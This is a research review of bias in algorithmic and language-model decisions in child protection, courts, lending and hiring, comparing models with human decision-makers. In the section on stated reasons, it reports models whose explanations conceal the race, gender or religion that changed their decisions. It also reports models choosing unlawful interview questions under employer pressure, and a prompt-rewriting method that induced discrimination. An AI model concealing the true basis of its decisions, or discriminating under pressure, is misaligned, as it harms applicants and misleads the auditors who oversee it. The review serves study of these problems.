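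The screeners' gap was 7.8 points before they had the tool, so they could have achieved nearly all of the apparent improvement by ignoring it. The result suggests that handing the decision to this tool would have widened the raw gap, but it doesn't show that using the tool made screeners fairer.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after the county introduced the tool. Racial gaps did not change significantly, and screeners were no more likely to override the tool for one racial group than for another.

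### Did the tool change the gap?

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, screeners referred reports involving Black children for investigation 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving only white children. After it was introduced, the gap fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

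| Gap in investigation rates, Black minus white | Screeners alone | Screeners with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues, by child | 7.8 points | 7.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, by report | 10.9 points | 7.6 points | – |

Cheng's team emphasised the difference between the last two columns, and Rittenhouse and colleagues studied the difference between the first two, so both results can be true. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the tool-alone comparison purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The teams also differ on how much the gap changed after the tool arrived, perhaps because Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at a longer period beforehand and counted reports instead of children.

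Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated something close to the conditional gap by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment. This gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. They measured maltreatment by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months, so the estimate depends on the agency's own later decisions.

Screening in the highest-scoring reports by default seems to have mattered more than showing the score. Among those reports, which could be screened out only with a supervisor's approval, the racial gap fell by 6 points, or 65%, and stayed down. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly rebounded.

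This before-and-after comparison assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. For removals from home, the researchers had a better check, because the tool could not affect reports that must be investigated by law. Relative to those reports, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, although the estimate is only just statistically significant by a lenient standard. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool.

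A gap can narrow because an agency investigates more white families, which may not help Black families. NCCPR (2019), a campaign group critical of child removal, raised this objection to the county's earlier claims of success. The objection has some merit, since the tool mainly increased investigations of high-scoring reports. But the share of reports that were investigated without any allegation being upheld fell by 18% for both races. The share that screeners closed but that were followed by foster care within six months also fell, by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The tool seems to have improved the choice of which families to investigate in both groups, if the agency's own findings are a fair measure of who needed a visit.

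### Randomised trials of similar tools

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of the families. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

Hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21% among children whose team could see the score, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. That estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also improved. The agency did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores, but the teams chose better which families to investigate.

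Without the score, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. With the score, they investigated significantly fewer low-scoring Black children, and Grimon and Mills found no clear rise in harm to them. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, so this result needs to be confirmed elsewhere. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, though chance could explain those changes.

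The researchers then simulated using the score alone to select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. This would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without any score. People therefore appear to have reduced the tool's gaps, although the tool also reduced one of theirs. Unlike the Allegheny comparison, this one holds the investigation rate fixed, but it still uses the tool for a task it wasn't designed for. The score summarises a family's history and leaves out the allegation that prompted the call.

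A second trial randomised access to a score for 4,752 reports in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found that access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced later reports of maltreatment. It found no evidence that access widened racial gaps.

However, the effects may not last. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses about 130,000 records from a county in the western United States, where a technical problem kept staff from seeing scores in afternoon meetings but not in morning ones. It found that the score reduced investigations of low-risk families, but that the effect faded. The paper also cites two studies of tools used after an agency has decided to investigate, which suggest that such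 tools may increase intervention in low-income families, even where racial gaps narrow.

### Why child protection differs from the courts

The court results differ from the screeners' partly because the studies made different comparisons. In Kentucky, the gap widened relative to what judges would have done without the recommendation. The mid-Atlantic bail study compared judges' decisions after seeing a score with the score itself, as Cheng's team did for screeners. It found that most judges' overrides made decisions less equal, whereas the screeners improved on their tool.

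A likely reason is that a bail score covers many of the facts that matter most to a judge, whereas a child-protection score leaves out the current allegation. In the Colorado county, for example, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. A family with a long history may need no visit if the new complaint doesn't describe abuse or neglect. Overriding the score in such cases accounts for the allegation that the score leaves out.

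How the work is organised probably matters too. Uneven responses by judges across Kentucky may have widened the gap there, whereas Allegheny's screeners work in one office under supervisors. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, after the tool arrived, racial gaps varied less across the 29 screeners they could follow. Colorado's teams had to decide unanimously, and the score narrowed gaps more in larger teams. No study has varied these features separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

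### Do reviewers notice biased advice?

The child-protection tools were imperfect, but nobody built them to be unfair. Experiments can test whether reviewers notice when advice is biased.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an ordinary AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the ordinary system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias.

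An early account of the project by EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". That is compatible with following both systems equally often, and neither habit filters out bias. Suppose that reviewers follow 30% of recommendations at random and otherwise decide for themselves, with a 4-point gap against women. If the advice has a 20-point gap, the final gap is

(0.3 × 20) + (0.7 × 4) = 8.8 points

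With fair advice, it is 2.8 points. The reviewers reduced the effect of the system's bias only by giving the system's advice little weight, which reduced the benefit of fair advice to the same degree. To correct bias, they would have to reject unfair recommendations more often than fair ones.

People may follow biased advice much more closely when they have little other information. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some people were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

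Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates made people 13% more likely to pick those who didn't fit a stereotype about race and the job's status. This increase was far too small to cancel the effect of strongly biased advice.

The 90% figure is probably close to an upper limit. The white and non-white candidates had similar qualifications, so participants gave up nothing by following the advice, and they were not filling a real job. Experts with more information can behave very differently. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomised which of two equally accurate scores admissions officers saw for 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The two models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but an applicant's chance of admission was not meaningfully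 higher when officers saw the higher score. The officers, who also had essays and recommendation letters, protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models by judging independently, though the experiment doesn't show whether their own judgements were fair.

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green argues that people generally can't do what the policies ask, since they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in biased ways. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because having a human reviewer reassures the public and gives officials someone else to blame.

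Green concludes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that its proposed form of oversight works, and let the public review that evidence. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the person from the decision.

Catching bias is only one reason to keep a person involved. Corrêa (2025), reviewing arguments about European AI regulation, identifies accountability as another, since oversight makes a named person responsible. A social worker can also act on something a family tells them that the records leave out. The Colorado trial also shows that professionals sometimes make better decisions with an algorithm than without one, and may narrow the algorithm's gaps in the process.

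This reply shows that oversight can work, which Green doesn't need to deny. The Colorado county had good reason to trust its arrangement because researchers had tested it there. A rule that only requires a person to approve each decision provides no such evidence. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment would have satisfied that rule while letting discrimination through. Holding reviewers accountable can also be unfair if they are blamed for errors they had no realistic way to detect.

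Checking individual reviewers is difficult too. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether an algorithm has unduly influenced someone requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In discrimination cases that is often disputed, because European courts rely heavily on context and have no single statistical definition of fairness. Randomising access to the advice, as the Colorado researchers did, avoids part of this problem by showing how the advice changes decisions on average without settling which decision was right in each case.

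### Why people follow advice they doubt

A recommendation can change a decision without changing what the person believes. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe how people may treat the recommendation as the default, so that departing from it has a downside. A judge might fear the consequences of releasing someone rated high-risk, for example, or an employee might want to avoid an audit. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and the recommendation can set the point from which they measure losses.

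A simple version of the idea shows its effect. Suppose a social worker thinks there is a probability p that a child is in danger. A needless investigation has a cost of F and a missed case has a cost of M. The social worker should investigate when

p > F / (F + M)

Now add 2 to the cost of any mistake made against the tool's advice.

| Tool's advice | Cost of a needless investigation (F) | Cost of a missed case (M) | Investigate if the risk is above |
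|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Investigate | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Don't investigate | 3 | 4 | 43% |

A social worker who puts the risk at 30% would investigate without any advice but not if the tool advised against it, even though their estimate is still 30%. If the tool wrongly advises against investigating one group more often than others, its bias affects decisions even when social workers judge the risk more accurately than the tool.

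The theory fits Kentucky and Virginia, where lenient recommendations seem to have protected judges from blame for being lenient. Fear of blame is a less likely explanation for Wilson and colleagues' results, because participants faced no consequences for disagreeing with the recommendation. They may have used it as a starting point or to break ties.

One remedy is to withhold some recommendations. In a later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 simulated hiring decisions with different kinds of advice. The best design was based on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were unsure. People who received it made better decisions than both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. The experiment measured the quality of hiring decisions, not gaps between groups.

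Such results are the exception. In a 2021 review by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, people assisted by an algorithm outperformed both unassisted people and the algorithm alone in only 16 of 53 articles that compared all three. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people and algorithms together did worse than the better of the two alone. These results don't show that advice usually makes people worse, because someone whose accuracy rises from 70% to 78% with help from an algorithm that scores 80% has improved but still does worse than the algorithm alone. The studies also measured performance, and a more accurate decision-maker may still treat groups unequally.

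### When do overrides help?

Overrides are most likely to help when the person has relevant information that the algorithm lacks. A technical fault in Allegheny's tool made it possible to test this. Some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw incorrect scores for some families, but they could still read the records and knew what the caller had said. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and that they usually did not close a case just because its score was mistakenly low.

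People with extra information can still make worse decisions, because they can give weight to the wrong things. Most of the bail judges, and the managers who often overrode a job test, had met the people they were judging, but their overrides still tended to lead to worse results.

Feedback could help people learn which of their impressions to trust, but many never get it. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they investigated or turned away. Judges may hear about their mistaken releases but not their mistaken detentions, because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. A reviewer who sees only one type of error is likely to overcorrect for it, and may do so mostly against a group they already trust less.

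Accountability can help or hurt. Requiring a supervisor's approval to close high-scoring cases seems to have made Allegheny's screeners more consistent and narrowed the racial gap. But Fogliato and colleagues found that, in those same cases, screeners had a slight tendency to follow scores that were wrong. When staff have to give reasons only for disagreeing with the algorithm, agreeing is the safer choice. If the agency also reviewed a random sample of cases in which staff had agreed, they would have a reason to think about either decision.

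## Are language models fairer judges of people than humans are?

Lenders and employers can now take advice from a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text. It can read a file and give a judgement in words, but it is harder to check for bias than a risk score.

Researchers can ask whether a risk score's one stated target, such as rearrest, is biased, but a language model has no such target. Developers train it to predict the next word in web pages, books and other text, then adjust it toward the kinds of answers they want. An employer describes the task in a written prompt, which may not specify whether a good applicant is one who stays for years, one who works fast or one whom past recruiters would have chosen.

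A language model also reads free text. The designers of a bail score can leave out race, but a résumé that a language model reads may reveal it through a name, a college or a club. The same model can also give a different answer when the wording of the prompt changes, so a bank that has tested one prompt for bias can't assume the next one is free of it.

Researchers usually test language models with matched files that differ only in a sign of race or gender. Few of these studies also measure how people treat similar files.

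### Mortgage applications with altered race

For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. They ran the main experiment in April 2024, so its results are for models that are now old.

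GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical files. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect. The model also recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, and both gaps were larger for riskier borrowers. At a credit score of 654, a Black borrower with an average-sized loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

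The researchers also tested seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight recommended higher rates for Black applicants, and the more advanced models were not always fairer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had an approval gap of 9.8 points, much larger than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet's.

For GPT-4 Turbo, the size of the gap depended on how the prompt signalled race and on whether it warned against bias.

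| What the prompt contained | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Race, plus an instruction to "use no bias" | None | 0.14 points |
| Race, plus an instruction to obey fair-lending law | About 2.5 points | About 0.25 points |
| A typically Black or white name instead of race | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| A city with many or few Black residents instead of race | No clear gap | 0.06 points |

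Telling the model to use no bias removed the approval gap but left about 40% of the interest rate gap, so a lender that checked only approvals would have missed the remaining bias.

Bhutta and colleagues found a residual gap of about 2 percentage points in human lenders' rejections of Black applicants. As a rough comparison, GPT-4 Turbo's gap was about four times as large when the prompt stated the applicant's race, but no larger than the lenders' when the prompt gave only a name.

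Bowen and colleagues also compared the model with real lenders on the same files, using 1,000 approved loans with true credit scores. The lenders had charged Black borrowers an average of 0.15 percentage points more than white borrowers, and most of that gap disappeared after controls for credit risk. Without information on race, the model recommended rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers, but after similar controls the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers disclosed each borrower's race, the raw gap rose to 0.68 points, and a significant gap remained after controls. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, so the extra charge had no obvious justification. Because the comparison covers only approved loans, it can't show whether the model would have refused people more fairly.

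Audits from 2026 give mixed results. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took thousands of real loan applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They changed only the applicant's neighbourhood, to a mostly white area with a similar income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt included the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race.

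The largest gap came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from July 2024. In New York, it denied 54.7% of applications from mainly Hispanic areas but 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white areas. Mistral-7B, another small model from 2024, had almost no gap. Instructions against bias did not reliably narrow the gaps, and some widened them. The study has no human baseline for these gaps because lenders had turned down every applicant in it.

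A test based on names can give a more reassuring answer. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England gave Google's Gemma-3-12B, a 2025 model, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and found no racial gap in approvals. They report similar results for Llama-3.1-8B, so a model that passes a test with names may still fail one with neighbourhoods.

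### Why do résumé audits point in different directions?

Early résumé audits had different results on which applicants language models favour. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which models favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, and a 2025 study in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

One reason is that the models changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model decided whether to offer a phone interview to pairs of invented applicants for real US jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in name. The table shows five models.

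| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 points in favour of white names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | No clear gap | 5.8 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 1.0 point in favour of Black names | 2.1 points in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 0.7 points in favour of Black names | 0.2 points in favour of women (weak evidence) |
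| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models less biased first overshot and then improved. This explanation fits the sequence of OpenAI models, but the researchers did not test it by comparing one model before and after such training. They also tested only one model from 2023.

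This audit takes its human baseline from a 2022 field experiment whose design it follows. In that experiment, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Those employers favoured white names by 1.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo had a slightly larger gap, while most later models had smaller ones, usually favouring Black names. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which favoured Black names by 3 points. Replacing recruiters with GPT-5.4-mini might therefore reduce discrimination by name, but the employers and the models judged different applications.

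The net gap can also hide how often a name matters. Llama-3.1-8B offered an interview to only one of the two applicants in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. It favoured the applicant with the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the one with the white name in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average.

A model's bias also depends on what it is asked to decide. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names when it screened job applicants but treated mortgage applicants from minority neighbourhoods more harshly. Keita and colleagues made matching male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate the applicants' salaries. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by about 1% to 3%. Men earn more than women on average, so a model that estimates pay may be reproducing a real pay gap, whereas deciding whom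 to interview doesn't require it to predict pay.

The salary study also changed more than names, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a smaller test, the researchers separated these descriptions from the name, title and pronouns. The descriptions affected salary estimates in every case, while the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only half the cases. In that half, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. A study that changed only names would have found a smaller gap or none.

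### Bias that returns in realistic hiring prompts

Employers rarely use prompts as simple as the ones in most audits. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) started with a simple résumé test and added details that a real employer might include. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

The instructions kept racial gaps close to zero in the simple test. The researchers then added a company's name and location and a description of its culture, taken from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o (2024), Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates. The models also favoured women, generally by less.

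Small changes to the task had large effects. When the researchers asked the last three models to reason step by step before answering, the racial gap disappeared. The gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone under the 10% rule.

The gaps favouring Black candidates and women stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted the praise for diversity in the text from Meta's careers page, so that language doesn't seem to explain them. The cause remains unclear, and an employer can't predict from a simple test how a model will behave with the employer's own prompt.

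Removing names may not solve the problem either. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. College names can signal things other than race, such as prestige, but a correction aimed at race greatly reduced the gap.

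### Do a model's stated reasons reveal bias?

A recruiter may not be able to catch a model's bias by reading its explanation. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they altered the candidate's apparent race or gender. None of its explanations cited race or gender.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic way to search for such hidden influences. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests facts that might affect a decision, such as fluency in Spanish. The system then creates versions of each application with and without that fact. It reports a hidden bias if the fact changes the tested model's decisions but the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

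The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, every hidden racial or gender bias they found favoured Black candidates or women, by about 3 to 5 points. They used the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Their search also found effects from factors that people had not thought to test, including applicants' English proficiency and the formality of their writing.

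In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12% of the decisions that changed. In one example, its explanation for rejecting an application was that the applicant's debt was a serious concern, while its explanation for approving an otherwise identical application was that other strengths outweighed the same debt.

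Models sometimes mention the facts that influence their judgments of people. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded many facts from their results because the models had cited them. But they counted a statement that race was "not a factor" as citing race, so a model could deny an influence and still be counted as mentioning it.

Models can also treat groups unequally in the reasons they give for a decision. Agarwal and colleagues had each model choose from the nine standard reasons US lenders give for denying a mortgage. When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the version from a minority neighbourhood. Mistral-7B did this even though its denial rates barely differed. An applicant given more reasons may have more to fix before reapplying, and an audit that counts only approvals would miss this.

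Instructions against bias also widened the gap in how often the models chose "Other", from which an applicant can learn almost nothing about how to improve or challenge the decision. The models' reasons poorly matched those of the real lenders, so the models were not simply copying how the lenders treated these applicants.

### Correcting a model from the inside

Telling a model to ignore race doesn't remove the information about race. Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text.

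They first gave the model two sets of text that differed in race and averaged its activations for each. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the activations that tracks race. They then moved every application to the midpoint along that direction:

new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose white names have an average position of 4 and Black names an average of 2. The correction moves an application at 4.5 and one at 1.8 to the midpoint, 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both corrections throughout the model.

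In the realistic hiring tests, the correction usually reduced gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using simple invented examples, but the correction also worked on real résumés, including those that revealed race only through the applicant's college. On a broad knowledge test, it barely changed the scores of two of the four models but lowered the other two models' scores by 1.1 and 3.7 points.

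The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an employer that uses a closed model over the internet usually can't apply it and depends on the developer to do so.

Research on mortgages suggests why prompts alone can be fragile. Gemma-3-12B treated Black and white names equally, but Tripathy and Buckmann found that its activations still distinguished them, and that the difference grew through most of the model's layers. At some settings, adding an enlarged version of that difference to the activations for white applicants reversed nearly all of the model's decisions. The same change in the opposite direction had much less effect.

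This shows that Gemma could still use the information. It doesn't show that Gemma was secretly discriminating in the original test, because the researchers multiplied the difference by as much as 40, far beyond anything in an ordinary application. They also found that another language model could rewrite the prompt until Gemma disadvantaged Black applicants, even though the prompt didn't openly ask for bias. A small amount of retraining had a similar effect, so a lender that adapts a model for its own use should test it again.

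### What a name test misses

A name test, which changes only the name on a résumé, misses score gaps caused by differences in the rest of the résumé, as do other tests with matched applications. Suppose a model adds 3 points to women's scores because of their names, but women in the applicant pool lose an average of 3 points because they have fewer years of recorded experience. Men and women then have the same average score. A name test would show a preference for women, and an employer who removed that preference would leave women's average score 3 points below men's.

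In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) created 60,800 invented résumés from US population data, so that education, experience, names and home states vary together roughly as they do among real workers. They then divided each model's gap between groups into the part that came from differences in education and experience and the part that came from differences in name and address. Across eight models and five occupations, they found patterns of discrimination that the overall gap did not show.

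Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as potentially legitimate reasons for a gap, but, as in *Griggs*, an employer might have to show that they matter for the job. The method also doesn't show which applicants would have done the job well, so it can't measure the conditional gap.

Writing style may also affect how language models score applicants. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Its *Humanless Resources?* reports that both gave higher scores to generic CVs written by ChatGPT than to CVs written by people, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. If some groups use ChatGPT less, this scoring could disadvantage them, and a test that changed only applicants' names would not detect it.

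Privacy International also submitted identical CVs to identical job adverts and got different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Talenteria uses OpenAI's technology for some of its screening, but the group could not establish whether a language model produced the scores.

Random variation in scores is unfair to the person who gets the low score, even though it doesn't favour one group over another. It also makes bias harder to detect. If two identical CVs can get different scores, a single pair of CVs that differ only in the name can't establish whether the model is biased, so an auditor needs many pairs to see whether the differences favour one group.

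### Comparisons with HR professionals and judges

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 language models and a group of HR professionals each choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Fifty of the 200 were unlawful under US employment law, covering matters such as disability, religion and childcare. The study compares models directly with humans, but it measures compliance with discrimination law rather than gaps between groups.

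When the prompt described only the job, 1.2% of the professionals' choices were unlawful, and the models' rates ranged from 0% to about 5%. Adding an invented company policy that required interviewers to assess personal matters raised the professionals' rate to 11.6%, and half of the models did worse than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, went from 0% to 63.4%, although its extended reasoning was switched off.

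This pressure affected some newer models less. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no measurable increase in unlawful choices. When given a similar memo about insurance requirements, GPT-5.4 chose unlawful questions 0.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

A detailed reminder of the law helped both people and models. It cut the professionals' rate from 11.6% to 1.9% when the company policy was in place, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 36.9% to 1.2%, averaged over four kinds of company pressure. The human figures come from only about 40 people in each condition, but they show that a model can lose its advantage over people when an employer's instructions conflict with the law.

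In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and how well the lower court's decision fit precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the earlier experiment behaved more like GPT-4o. The researchers could not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing the prompt.

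Ignoring sympathy could make decisions more equal if judges feel more of it for people like themselves, but it could also remove mercy that a defendant deserves. The experiment changed how one defendant appeared but not the defendant's race or gender, so it can't show whether human judges or language models would have the smaller gap between groups.

In a later lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a second experiment, about which state's law should apply to a dispute. The human judges were again less consistent than the AI. But following legal rules consistently in one task doesn't guarantee equal treatment in another. GPT-4o, whose rulings were unaffected by sympathy for the war crimes defendant, favoured Black job candidates when Karvonen and Marks added a company description to the prompt.

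## What changes when one model replaces many decision-makers?

Human decision-makers differ, which can give people a second chance. If one recruiter wrongly rejects an applicant, another may accept them. But if all employers use the same model, they will all make the same mistake.

Suppose ten employers each reject 60% of applicants. If they decide independently, the share of people whom all ten reject is

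0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

If all ten apply the same rule, the share is 60%. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so studying one employer at a time would not reveal the difference.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest if every field contains the same crop. Hiring usually falls between a single shared model and fully independent decisions, because many employers buy from the same few vendors but don't all use an identical model.

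### One vendor and 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied records of nearly 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics took game results from at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role and trained a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model therefore scored applicants on how closely they resembled people the employer had already hired, which can carry past bias forward. The models recommended about 58% of applications. Employers made the final decisions, but the researchers believe employers were very likely to reject anyone the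 model did not recommend.

US regulators use the four-fifths rule to judge whether a hiring process deserves investigation. It compares how often the process selects each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Adverse impact can start a disparate impact case but does not prove the employer broke the law. A 2025 executive order has made the future of disparate impact law uncertain.

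With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio among these groups is 0.9, which passes the test. Researchers from pymetrics had previously pooled the data this way and found no adverse impact.

Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps between groups, because a group may do well in one job and badly in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of warehouse and finance jobs. The table adds invented numbers to that example, with each group sending half its applications to each job.

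| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Finance | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 55% | 55% | 1.0 |

US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
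| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Some of the hundreds of positions will fail the test by chance, so these figures include a correction. Without it, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants. The gaps appeared even though the games did not openly reveal race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so the researchers think they missed some affected positions and applicants.

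Unlike the earlier experiments with job tests and résumé screening, the study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether recruiters would have treated these applicants more or less fairly. The claim in the Stanford HAI summary that the tools "increase racial bias" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The study also has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. The four-fifths rule compares raw selection rates, so the gap between applicants who would have performed equally well remains unknown.

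### Why were some people rejected everywhere?

Among people who applied to four positions, the models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and the models recommended rejecting 4% of them, about 20 people, from all ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. A more careful comparison by Bommasani and colleagues, using each position's own rejection rate, also found significantly more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

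The shared vendor probably explains part of this. Some employers used the same model, though few people applied to two employers that shared one. The games probably mattered more. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once took the same results to the next employer.

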